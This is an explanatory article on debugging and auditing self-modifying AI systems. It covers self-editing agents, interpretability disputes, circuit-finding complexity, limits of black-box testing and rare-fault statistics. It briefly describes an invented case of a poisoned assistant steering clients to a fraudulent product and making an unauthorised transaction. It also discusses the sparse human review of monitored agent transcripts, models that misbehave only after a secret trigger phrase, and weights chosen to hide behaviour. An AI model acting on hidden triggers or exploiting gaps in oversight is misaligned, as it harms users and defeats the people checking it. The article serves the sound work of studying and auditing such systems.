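# Debugging and Editing Very Large Self-Modifying AI Systems Through Partial Observation

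## What does debugging a self-modifying AI system involve?

Debugging means finding out why a system does something unwanted and stopping it from doing so again. In ordinary software, the cause is in code that programmers wrote and can read. Most of a modern AI system's behaviour comes instead from a neural network, a long list of numbers that an automatic procedure called training has adjusted until the network gives useful outputs. Nobody chose those numbers individually, and looking at them does not reveal what they are for.

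A self-modifying AI system changes its own internal numbers, the program code around them, or its standing instructions as it runs. By the time someone investigates a fault, the version that produced it may be gone. Investigators, whether people or programs, also work under partial observation, meaning they see only some of the system's inputs, outputs, internal numbers or successive versions. Often they can make only small changes to the system.

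### Weights, activations and training

A network with six stored numbers is enough to show the parts. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes:

- h₁ = max(0, 0.5x₁ + 1x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, 1x₁ − 3x₂)
- y = 1.5h₁ + 2h₂

The coefficients 0.5, 1, 1, −3, 1.5 and 2 are the weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular input. The input (2, 1) gives activations of 2 and 0 and an output of 3. The input (4, 1) gives activations of 3 and 1 and an output of 6.5. The two units that compute h₁ and h₂ are neurons, and together they form a layer.

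Suppose the right answer for (2, 1) is 4. Training measures the error, here (3 − 4)² = 1, and calculates how fast the error would change with a small change in each weight. These rates make up the gradient. Training then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.02, the weight 0.5 becomes 0.62, the 1 beside it becomes 1.06, and 1.5 becomes 1.58. The other three weights don't change, because the second neuron was at zero and didn't contribute to the answer. The output for (2, 1) rises from 3 to 3.63. The list of differences (+0.12, +0.06, 0, 0, +0.08, 0) is the weight update, or diff.

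A large language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector called its hidden state. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each layer writes to the hidden state through two matrices of weights. One is in an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other is in an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is similar to the six-weight network above but larger. The largest model in the paper has 27 billion weights and 64 layers, which is no longer large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone can download, has about a trillion weights, and the makers of the leading closed models generally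 do not publish how many theirs have.

### The five steps

The training step in the example did some damage. For (4, 1), the network used to give the correct answer, 6.5, and now gives 7.59.

Somebody first has to notice this, by testing that input or hearing a complaint about it. Next they locate the fault. The second neuron contributes 2 to the answer, as it did before, so the excess must come through the first. Then they explain the fault. Both inputs use the first neuron, so raising its weights for one input also raised the answer to the other. The fourth step is to change something, and an engineer might cut the second neuron's output weight from 2 to 0.907. That neuron is at zero on (2, 1), so the change preserves the earlier gain, and the answer for (4, 1) returns to 6.50. The last step is to check the result, and the choice of test inputs matters.

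| Input | Correct answer | Original weights | After the training step | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| (4, 1) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.59 | 6.50 |
| (6, 1) | 12 | 12 | 13.55 | 10.27 |

The repair cancelled the fault on one input without removing its cause. On (6, 1), which was not used in the diagnosis, it changed an error of 1.55 into an error of 1.73 in the opposite direction.

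Debugging a deployed AI system involves looking beyond the network itself. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the assistant's reference store, a hidden instruction in its input, a recent model update, or a weak permission check. The firm replays the suspect document, which does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model's provider, which holds the training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. The regulator has only transcripts and learns that the provider has already updated the model, so its investigation barely gets past the first step. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that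 investigators need a verifiable, timestamped record tying each observed behaviour to the exact version and configuration that produced it, but such records are not standard today.

### How a system can modify itself

The easiest form to follow is an agent that edits its own program. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files and act on the results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model fixed and has the agent rewrite the Python code around it. In each round, an agent from a growing archive reads the logs of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent then takes a coding test. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. Any programmer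 would recognise the kinds of changes the agents made, such as an editing tool that replaces a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) extends the idea by letting an agent draw on the runs of agents from other branches of the family tree. Live-SWE-agent, one of the systems surveyed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

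An agent can also edit its instructions without changing its code. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six commercial models an empty system prompt, the text a model receives before every conversation. The models had tools to draft a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and either adopt it or stop. Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped within three versions, while one GPT-4o run, which Stroganov extended by hand, went past a hundred. Each provider also set hidden defaults that Stroganov could neither see nor control, so even a full history of the prompts describes only part of the system.

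The next form of self-modification changes the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications. A short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, trains the model on that list, and the model is then tested on questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then favours the kinds of list that led to better answers. A 7-billion-weight model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after fine-tuning on the raw passage and 47.0% after fine-tuning on its own lists. In a second task, the model also chose settings for its own training, including the learning rate. Fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added matrices (low-rank adapters) and doesn't change the original weights.

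With SEAL there is still a separate moment at which training happens. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, removed it. Their 3-billion-weight model can look back over only the last 8,000 tokens of a text, and it retains what came earlier by training on the text as it goes. After every block of 1,000 tokens it applies the same rule as the six-weight network:

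Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient over block i)

Here W stands for the weights that may change, η is the learning rate, and the error is how badly the model predicted each next token in the block. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore produces 128 updates. Only the MLP weights in the last quarter of the layers change, and each of those layers also has a second, fixed MLP to protect what the model learned earlier.

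The changed weights preserve the exact wording of the text poorly. *Learning Long Context at Inference* reports that the model recovered a short string hidden somewhere in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a standard transformer. Other designs of this type may preserve it better. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports over 90% on a similar test at eight times the training length, though its models had at most 1.3 billion weights and used a different update rule.

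A model can also write new weights directly, without training. Fan and colleagues gave a model a Python session containing its own weights. The model could run itself and measure its activations, but it could not use gradients or optimisers. Some of its edits made it more accurate.

In the loosest form of self-modification, the system that changes itself is the whole laboratory rather than any single model, and models do part of the work on their successors. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic estimates its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without humans. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of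 its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that there is no standard way to measure this share and that AI systems may end up grading AI work, so the 26% is a rough number.

These systems differ a good deal in how fast they change and in what an investigator could go back to afterwards.

| Form | How often it changes | Record left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent edits its code (Zhang and colleagues) | 80 rounds in about two weeks | Archive of working versions, with code changes and test results |
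| Model edits its instructions (Stroganov) | Usually up to 20 versions a run | Every draft and test conversation, plus a note from each version to the next |
| Model writes its own training data (Zweiger and colleagues) | Once per passage; 30–45 seconds to train and test each candidate | The generated text, and a weight update in raw numbers |
| Weights change during reading (Tandon and colleagues) | Every 1,000 tokens | The text itself; intermediate weights only if someone saves them |
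| Model writes its own weights (Fan and colleagues) | At most one submitted edit per session | The program that made the edit, the stated reasons and the test results |
| Models help build successors (Mint) | Continuous work, feeding into later models | Internal documents and agent transcripts |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. Activations come first, because the next request may overwrite them, and weights come near the stable end. This ranking does not hold for a model that updates its weights every thousand tokens. Its weights at the moment of a fault disappear almost as quickly as its activations, so anyone who wants them later must have saved them or must rerun the same text from the same starting point.

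### Levels of access

Auditors usually describe access as black-, grey- or white-box. The first and last terms are fairly settled. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, and white-box access includes the activations and weights. "Grey-box" is a mess. For Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, it means a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun it means the logs, prompts and reference documents of a deployed system, with no view of the model's internals whatever. It is clearer to name the levels by what an investigator can do:

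- Outputs only. The investigator has transcripts or logs and cannot ask anything further. The regulator in the invented case starts here.
- Chosen inputs. The investigator can try (6, 1) on the small network and discover the bad answer, but would have to infer from many such answers that there are two neurons inside.
- Activations. The investigator sees that the second neuron is at 0 on (2, 1) and at 3 on (6, 1).
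- Weights. The investigator holds the stored numbers and, given two versions, the diff between them.
- Temporary internal changes. The investigator sets h₂ to zero for one run and watches what happens to the output. The next run is normal.
- Lasting edits. The investigator overwrites a weight, as with the 0.907 above, or fine-tunes the model, and the change affects every later input.

The last two change the system, while the first four leave it as it was. An item on the list does not always require the ones before it. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which outside evaluators could use some internal methods without holding the weights, and a customer of a fine-tuning service makes lasting edits to a model without seeing inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts training data, source code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access, which settled the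 matter in the invented case.

### Why observation is partial

Sometimes the holder of the system withholds access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes growing secrecy about data and model designs to competition between companies. Charnock and colleagues add two other reasons: an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the weights, and safeguards take up staff time. They think practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms, could deal with most of these problems. Evaluators may also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has since said it plans to place outside evaluators inside the company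 with access comparable to its employees', though this plan covers only one company.

The other cause is the effort that review takes, which limits even those with full access. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. A second automated system reviews the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human, according to Mint. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand. Together, these figures imply that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people look at one in every one or two million. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become the bottleneck for code.

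More access would help an outside evaluator but not the company's own reviewers, who may already open any transcript. Practical limits also restrict the information a system has about itself. The SEAL model's reward depends on its current weights, but the model writes its updates without access to those weights because, as Zweiger and colleagues note, fitting them into its input is infeasible.

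## Why is a very large model hard to inspect when every number in it is available?

A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion weights. About 30,000 people, as many as there were agents on Anthropic's platform in August, could split the work and finish in just over a year. A computer can read them all in minutes, because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and a fast disk delivers several gigabytes a second.

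A very large model is hard to inspect partly because its weights have too many relations to examine one by one. A trillion weights form about 5 × 10²³ pairs, and pairs are only the simplest relation. A program that examined a billion pairs a second would take some 16 million years to get through them.

### What a single weight reveals

The relations matter because a weight has no fixed meaning by itself. In the six-weight network above, doubling the two weights going into the first neuron and halving the one coming out, from 1.5 to 0.75, leaves every output the same. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, also leaves every output the same, although it changes the number in all six positions in the list.

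The same weights can also amount to different formulas, depending on which neurons are on. On the input (2, 1), the second neuron is off, and the network computes 0.75x₁ + 1.5x₂. On (4, 1), both neurons are on, and it computes 2.75x₁ − 4.5x₂. Two neurons have four possible on/off patterns, and three hundred have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons.

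### Three features in two dimensions

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their working parts, began with the hope that each neuron would stand for one thing. Researchers later thought they had found that combinations of neurons stand for things instead. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this saves nothing, but a thousand neurons form 499,500. The pairs become ambiguous when a cat and a chair appear together, because all three neurons fire, just as they would for a cat and some bread.

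Superposition is the hypothesis that networks do something like this routinely. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents internally. Under superposition a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a vector in the space of activations, and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features, A, B and C, with only two numbers. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

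- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero.

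| Active features | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature exactly when it is the only one active. If only A is active, it produces a reading of −0.5 for B, which the cut-off at zero removes. If A and B are both active, each halves the other's reading. If all three are active, they cancel out, and every reading is zero, just as when none is active.

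Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active in about 1% of the cases where at least one is. If each is active 20% of the time, that share rises to about one in five. Features also interfere less in larger spaces, since two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 here.

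Suppose a model uses two numbers to store three features, A, B and C, each as a direction. A raises the first number, and B and C both lower it, so a value of −0.5 could mean either B or C. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic. The two numbers don't show where the three directions are, so most researchers have looked for them by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder.

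A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In the easiest to picture, two features are stored in two numbers along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each number depends on both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles, and the network stores no more features than it has dimensions.

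### The dispute over single neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (2020), which Nick Cammarata co-wrote with Chris Olah, helped make it famous. The paper was otherwise hopeful, and described circuits in which neurons for wheels and windows combine into one for cars. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons, then scored each explanation by simulating the neuron from it. The result was discouraging, as Cammarata counts only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpreted in 2023. Olah has said that a large part of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

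In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He calls his argument a working hypothesis. He compares two explanations of polysemantic neurons. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things only because they rarely occur together. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so the grouping carries almost no information, and an investigator has to untangle the network before studying it. Under what he calls recursive generalization, a neuron starts with one job and takes on others that grow out of it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

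He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also fires for V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes have the opposite effect on it. A 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

Cammarata's most controlled evidence also comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He blames architectural faults that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made those faults look worse. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't explain the difference if the number of weights stayed the same.

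The figures for language models are less exact. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so the result depends much more on what counts as one meaning than on chance. Even if the 70% figure is right, some 92,000 of the model's neurons have no single main meaning.

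Many recent models have neurons that can push the hidden state either way along a direction. The positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, called its poles, can do different jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, he found that about 90% of poles have a single main job, counting those that have also grown minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and each of those neurons could still have two different jobs.

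The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore a comparison across different models, units and tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who otherwise responds warmly to the essay in *I Can See Everything*, also says the comparison is not like for like.

A more basic worry is that a clever reader could find a theme in a random mixture, since almost any collection of things has something in common. Cammarata gives an example that is evidence against this. One neuron in a frontier language model fired on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. That is a good result for one neuron, but examples that an enthusiast chose can't show how often neurons have a real theme.

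A better test is whether a short description of a neuron predicts when it fires. The follow-up paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion published in November, ran this test with random directions as a baseline. It concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. It also allows for neurons with more than one mode of operation, such as one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

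Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers to see what changed. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron fires on two unrelated topics but has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions, but someone tracing a fault on one input mostly needs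 to know what the neuron did that time.

### From neurons to the whole computation

Most of the criticism concerns a different claim, that anyone now understands the model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, lists several objections from October, before the two technical studies appeared. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda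 also thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Potts's "hunch" is harder to maintain after November, but Hilton's objection is unaffected, because 90% and 0.01% measure different things. In the six-weight network, the second neuron fires when x₁ is more than three times x₂. This describes the neuron completely, but the network's output also depends on the neuron's output weight and the other neuron's activity. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

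A list of neuron meanings also leaves out part of the model. The neurons in this dispute are in the MLP blocks, but about a third of GPT-2 XL's weights are in attention blocks. Even if most neurons have one clear function, a behaviour that depends on many neurons will probably involve some that don't. If it depends on 50 neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one clear function, the chance that all 50 do is about 0.5%.

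Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer constrains its neighbours, so explanations aren't independent and get easier to find and check as more are filled in. On this view, understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out a vague concept such as deception. He concludes that studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs, but calls this last step highly speculative. He has also acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Combinations clearly do matter for facts, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

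### The complexity of finding circuits

An engineer tracing a fault would like to find the smallest set of neurons and connections, or circuit, that still gives the faulty answer when the rest of the network is off. Trying every set is infeasible, because GPT-2 XL has about 2 × 10⁴⁸ sets of ten neurons alone. A better algorithm might avoid most of that work. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such an algorithm can exist for multilayer perceptrons.

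Many versions of the question have been proved intractable. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's answer on one input is NP-hard. A method that solved it quickly in every case would also quickly solve a huge family of scheduling and logic problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A proposed circuit is easy to check on one input by running it. If it has to match the network on every input, even checking can become intractable, because a hundred yes-or-no inputs allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Many of the problems stay hard when the circuit is small, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't make them tractable in general.

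Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also found useful questions that a program can answer quickly. One is which neurons fire on every example in one set and on none in another, since the program can check the neurons one at a time. Another is how to find a working circuit with at least one neuron that it cannot do without. The whole network works and the empty one doesn't, so switching off the neurons one by one, in any order, must break the answer at some point. The program can find such a point by testing halfway through the order, then halfway through whichever half contains a break, and so on. This takes about 19 tests for 307,200 neurons. The neurons still on just before the break form the circuit, which may be enormous, because the procedure shows only that one of them is necessary.

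All the hardness results concern the worst case. A proof of NP-hardness shows that some networks encode a hard problem in their weights, so that finding the circuit would require solving that problem, but it doesn't show that training produces such networks. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is also NP-hard, yet programs routinely solve industrial cases with very many variables because those cases have regularities to exploit.

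The neuron studies are some evidence that trained networks have regularities too. If neurons for wheels feed a neuron for cars, a search can follow the meanings instead of trying sets of neurons at random. It may well find a circuit that works, but that doesn't rule out a smaller or quite different circuit that works as well. And someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could choose weights that lack those regularities.

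## What can be learned by watching a system without changing it?

An investigator who can't make sense of a model's internals can still record what the model does. How useful that record is depends partly on who chose the inputs. Suppose someone logs the original six-weight network in ordinary use, and every input happens to have x₂ = 1 and x₁ between 0 and 3. The formula 0.75x₁ + 1.5 fits the log perfectly, however long the log gets. For (6, 1) the formula predicts 6, but the network gives 12, because the second neuron switches on only when x₁ exceeds 3. An investigator who can choose the inputs could discover this with one test.

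Passively watching a model with fixed weights doesn't change it, and neither does choosing its inputs. But the model that Tandon and colleagues built learns from whatever it reads, so a long test changes it while the test is running.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore asked what someone could learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and watching its lamps. His paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, deals with machines with a finite number of internal states, which move between those states according to which button is pressed.

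Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, other machines would have produced the same record but would behave differently on some further input. For example, a machine that counts its inputs could copy the machine under study for the first million and do something else on the next. A longer experiment would rule out that machine, but not one that counts higher.

An investigator can't rule out behavior that hasn't appeared yet without knowing something about the system in advance, such as a limit on its number of states. Even such a limit may not help much. A two-button lock that opens after one particular sequence of 40 presses needs only about 41 states, but there are about a trillion sequences to try. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase is hard to test for the same reason.

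Moore's other result concerns a machine whose complete design the investigator already knows. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* gives the theorem: in some machines, an experiment exists to tell any two states apart, yet no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in. This machine, with one lamp and two buttons, is an example:

| State | Lamp | After the left button | After the right button |
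| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | On | 2 | 2 |

If the lamp is off, the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. The left button sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, and afterwards no sequence of presses can show which of the two the machine came from. The right button sends both 1 and 2 to state 3. If the machine started in state 1, pressing either button therefore makes it impossible to identify that starting state.

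With two copies of the machine in the same state, the investigator could identify that state by pressing left on one copy and right on the other. In state 1, left gives on and right gives off. In state 2 both give off, and in state 3 both give on.

*Inexhaustible uncertainty* likens the theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the velocity of an electron. The comparison overstates the difficulty for software, because engineers can routinely copy a model's files, which is impossible for an electron in an unknown state. They have to make the copy before asking the model the first question.

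### Learning from records and learning from questions

Moore's results limit what an experiment can establish. Computer scientists later studied how a learner could work out a whole machine from its behaviour. How it can do this again depends on who picks the examples.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold considered a learner that receives an endless stream of sequences that a machine accepts, and guesses after each one what the machine is. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct guess. Gold's results imply that no learner can do this for every finite-state machine. Suppose every example so far is a sequence of one to ten button presses. The machine might accept only those sequences, or it might accept any number of presses. If the learner guesses "any number" when the machine accepts at most ten, no example will ever contradict the guess. A learner that always guesses the smallest set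 that fits the examples avoids this mistake, but it will never settle if the machine accepts any number.

A learner can eventually identify a finite-state machine if it sees both accepted and rejected sequences, labelled as such, and every sequence eventually appears. It can go through a list of all finite-state machines and keep the first that fits the examples seen so far. However, it cannot determine when its answer is final, and Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest machine that fits a set of labelled examples is NP-hard. A file of user complaints is closer to the unlabelled stream, because it lists inputs that went wrong but doesn't confirm that the others went right.

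Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm uses queries instead. It can test whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. It can also submit a complete candidate machine to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which it is wrong.

L* can learn, for example, a machine with one button and a lamp that is lit at the start and after every third press. It queries the results of zero, one and two presses, which are lit, dark and dark. One press and two presses look alike, so L* proposes a two-state machine whose lamp goes dark at the first press and stays dark. The teacher replies that three presses light the lamp. One more press therefore lights the lamp after two presses but not after one, so those are different states. L* adds "one more press" to the tests it applies to every state, finds three states, and proposes the right machine.

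Each correction exposes at least one new state, so learning a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. The number of smaller questions grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest correction.

| | Gold's passive learner | Angluin's L* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Whatever turns up, with every relevant one appearing eventually | Whatever the learner asks about |
| Restarts | The learner doesn't control them | The machine returns to its starting state before each question |
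| Confirmation | None | A teacher who checks complete proposals |
| The machine | Finite and unchanging | Finite and unchanging |

L* depends most on the assumption that it has a teacher. For the 40-press lock, the teacher's first correction would reveal the combination, and without a teacher L* would have to guess it. Nobody can act as the teacher for a large neural network. Angluin showed that random tests can replace the teacher if the learner will accept a machine that is probably right about most inputs, but random tests would almost never find the combination.

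Even with a teacher, the number of states, n, is far too large for these methods to learn the whole system. A trillion 16-bit weights can take up to 2 to the power of 16 trillion settings, and in a model that rewrites itself, each setting is potentially a different state. These methods suit small abstractions of a system, such as the order in which an agent requests permissions.

### Two units that always agree

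Access to activations adds detail to the record but leaves a gap of its own. Suppose that a network takes an input x, that two internal units, u and v, both copy it, and that the output is always 3x. At least four networks fit this description:

| Output formula | u, v and output when x = 2 | Output when x = 2 and someone sets u to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3u | 2, 2, 6 | 0 |
| 3v | 2, 2, 6 | 6 |
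| 1.5u + 1.5v | 2, 2, 6 | 3 |
| 10u − 7v | 2, 2, 6 | −14 |

The four networks produce identical records for every value of x, so choosing the inputs doesn't help tell them apart. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, would predict equally well from u or v. If an engineer halved u's contribution to reduce an excessive output, the output would halve in the first network, stay the same in the second, and turn negative in the last.

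Causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with causes, has notation for the difference. P(y | u = 2) is the probability of an output y when an observer sees that u is 2, and P(y | do(u = 2)) is its probability when somebody sets u to 2. *Directed Information* (2026) explains that the two can differ when both variables share a common cause, as u and y share x here. In the second network, an observer who sees that u is 2 knows that the output is 6. If x is 1 and somebody sets u to 2, the output is 3.

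Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved in 2022 that the gap shown by the contrived pair of units is the normal situation. Their causal hierarchy theorem builds on Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions into what goes with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened had things been different. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) puts the result, observational data underdetermine the answers about interventions for almost all causal models. "Almost all" here means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half.

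According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), the theorem shows only that observational data do not determine the answers to some questions about interventions. An investigator with extra assumptions, such as a known wiring diagram, can often recover particular answers, but collecting more data of the same kind cannot. The paper constructs a family of systems with n variables in which the missing information about interventions grows in proportion to n², even with infinite observations, so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples what remains unknown.

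Units in a real network rarely agree on every input. If u and v differed on one input in a million, an investigator could use that input to tell the first two networks apart, but only if the log contained it and the investigator looked at it. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain recordings, as Jonas and Kording illustrated by applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor.

### What the weights add

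Anyone who has the weights can immediately see which of the four formulas is correct. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be inferred from recorded values, but the weights and the program that runs them are the mechanism that produced those values. In principle, an investigator could use the weights and program to calculate the network's full response to any given input, and how any internal change would affect it, without changing the running system.

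Computing time still limits what investigators can learn, because a large network has too many combinations of parts to try them all. Switching off each pair of neurons in GPT-2 XL in turn, at a thousand runs a second, would take a year and a half for a single input. A fault may also depend on an input that a user, document or other program will supply next month, which investigators can't find by examining the weights. So they test a sample of cases and estimate how often the rest will go wrong.

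### Estimating the rate of rare faults

Let p be the probability that a system fails on one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

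p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If the real rate were above that bound, fewer than one in twenty such experiments would finish without a failure. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures in a heavily used system. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The figures for Anthropic's internal platform imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so that rate would mean 15,000 to 30,000 failures a week. Supporting an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate takes three million trials without a failure.

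The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). For example, if the checker misses nine failures in ten, 10,000 trials with no detected failures give the same bound as 1,000 trials with a perfect checker.

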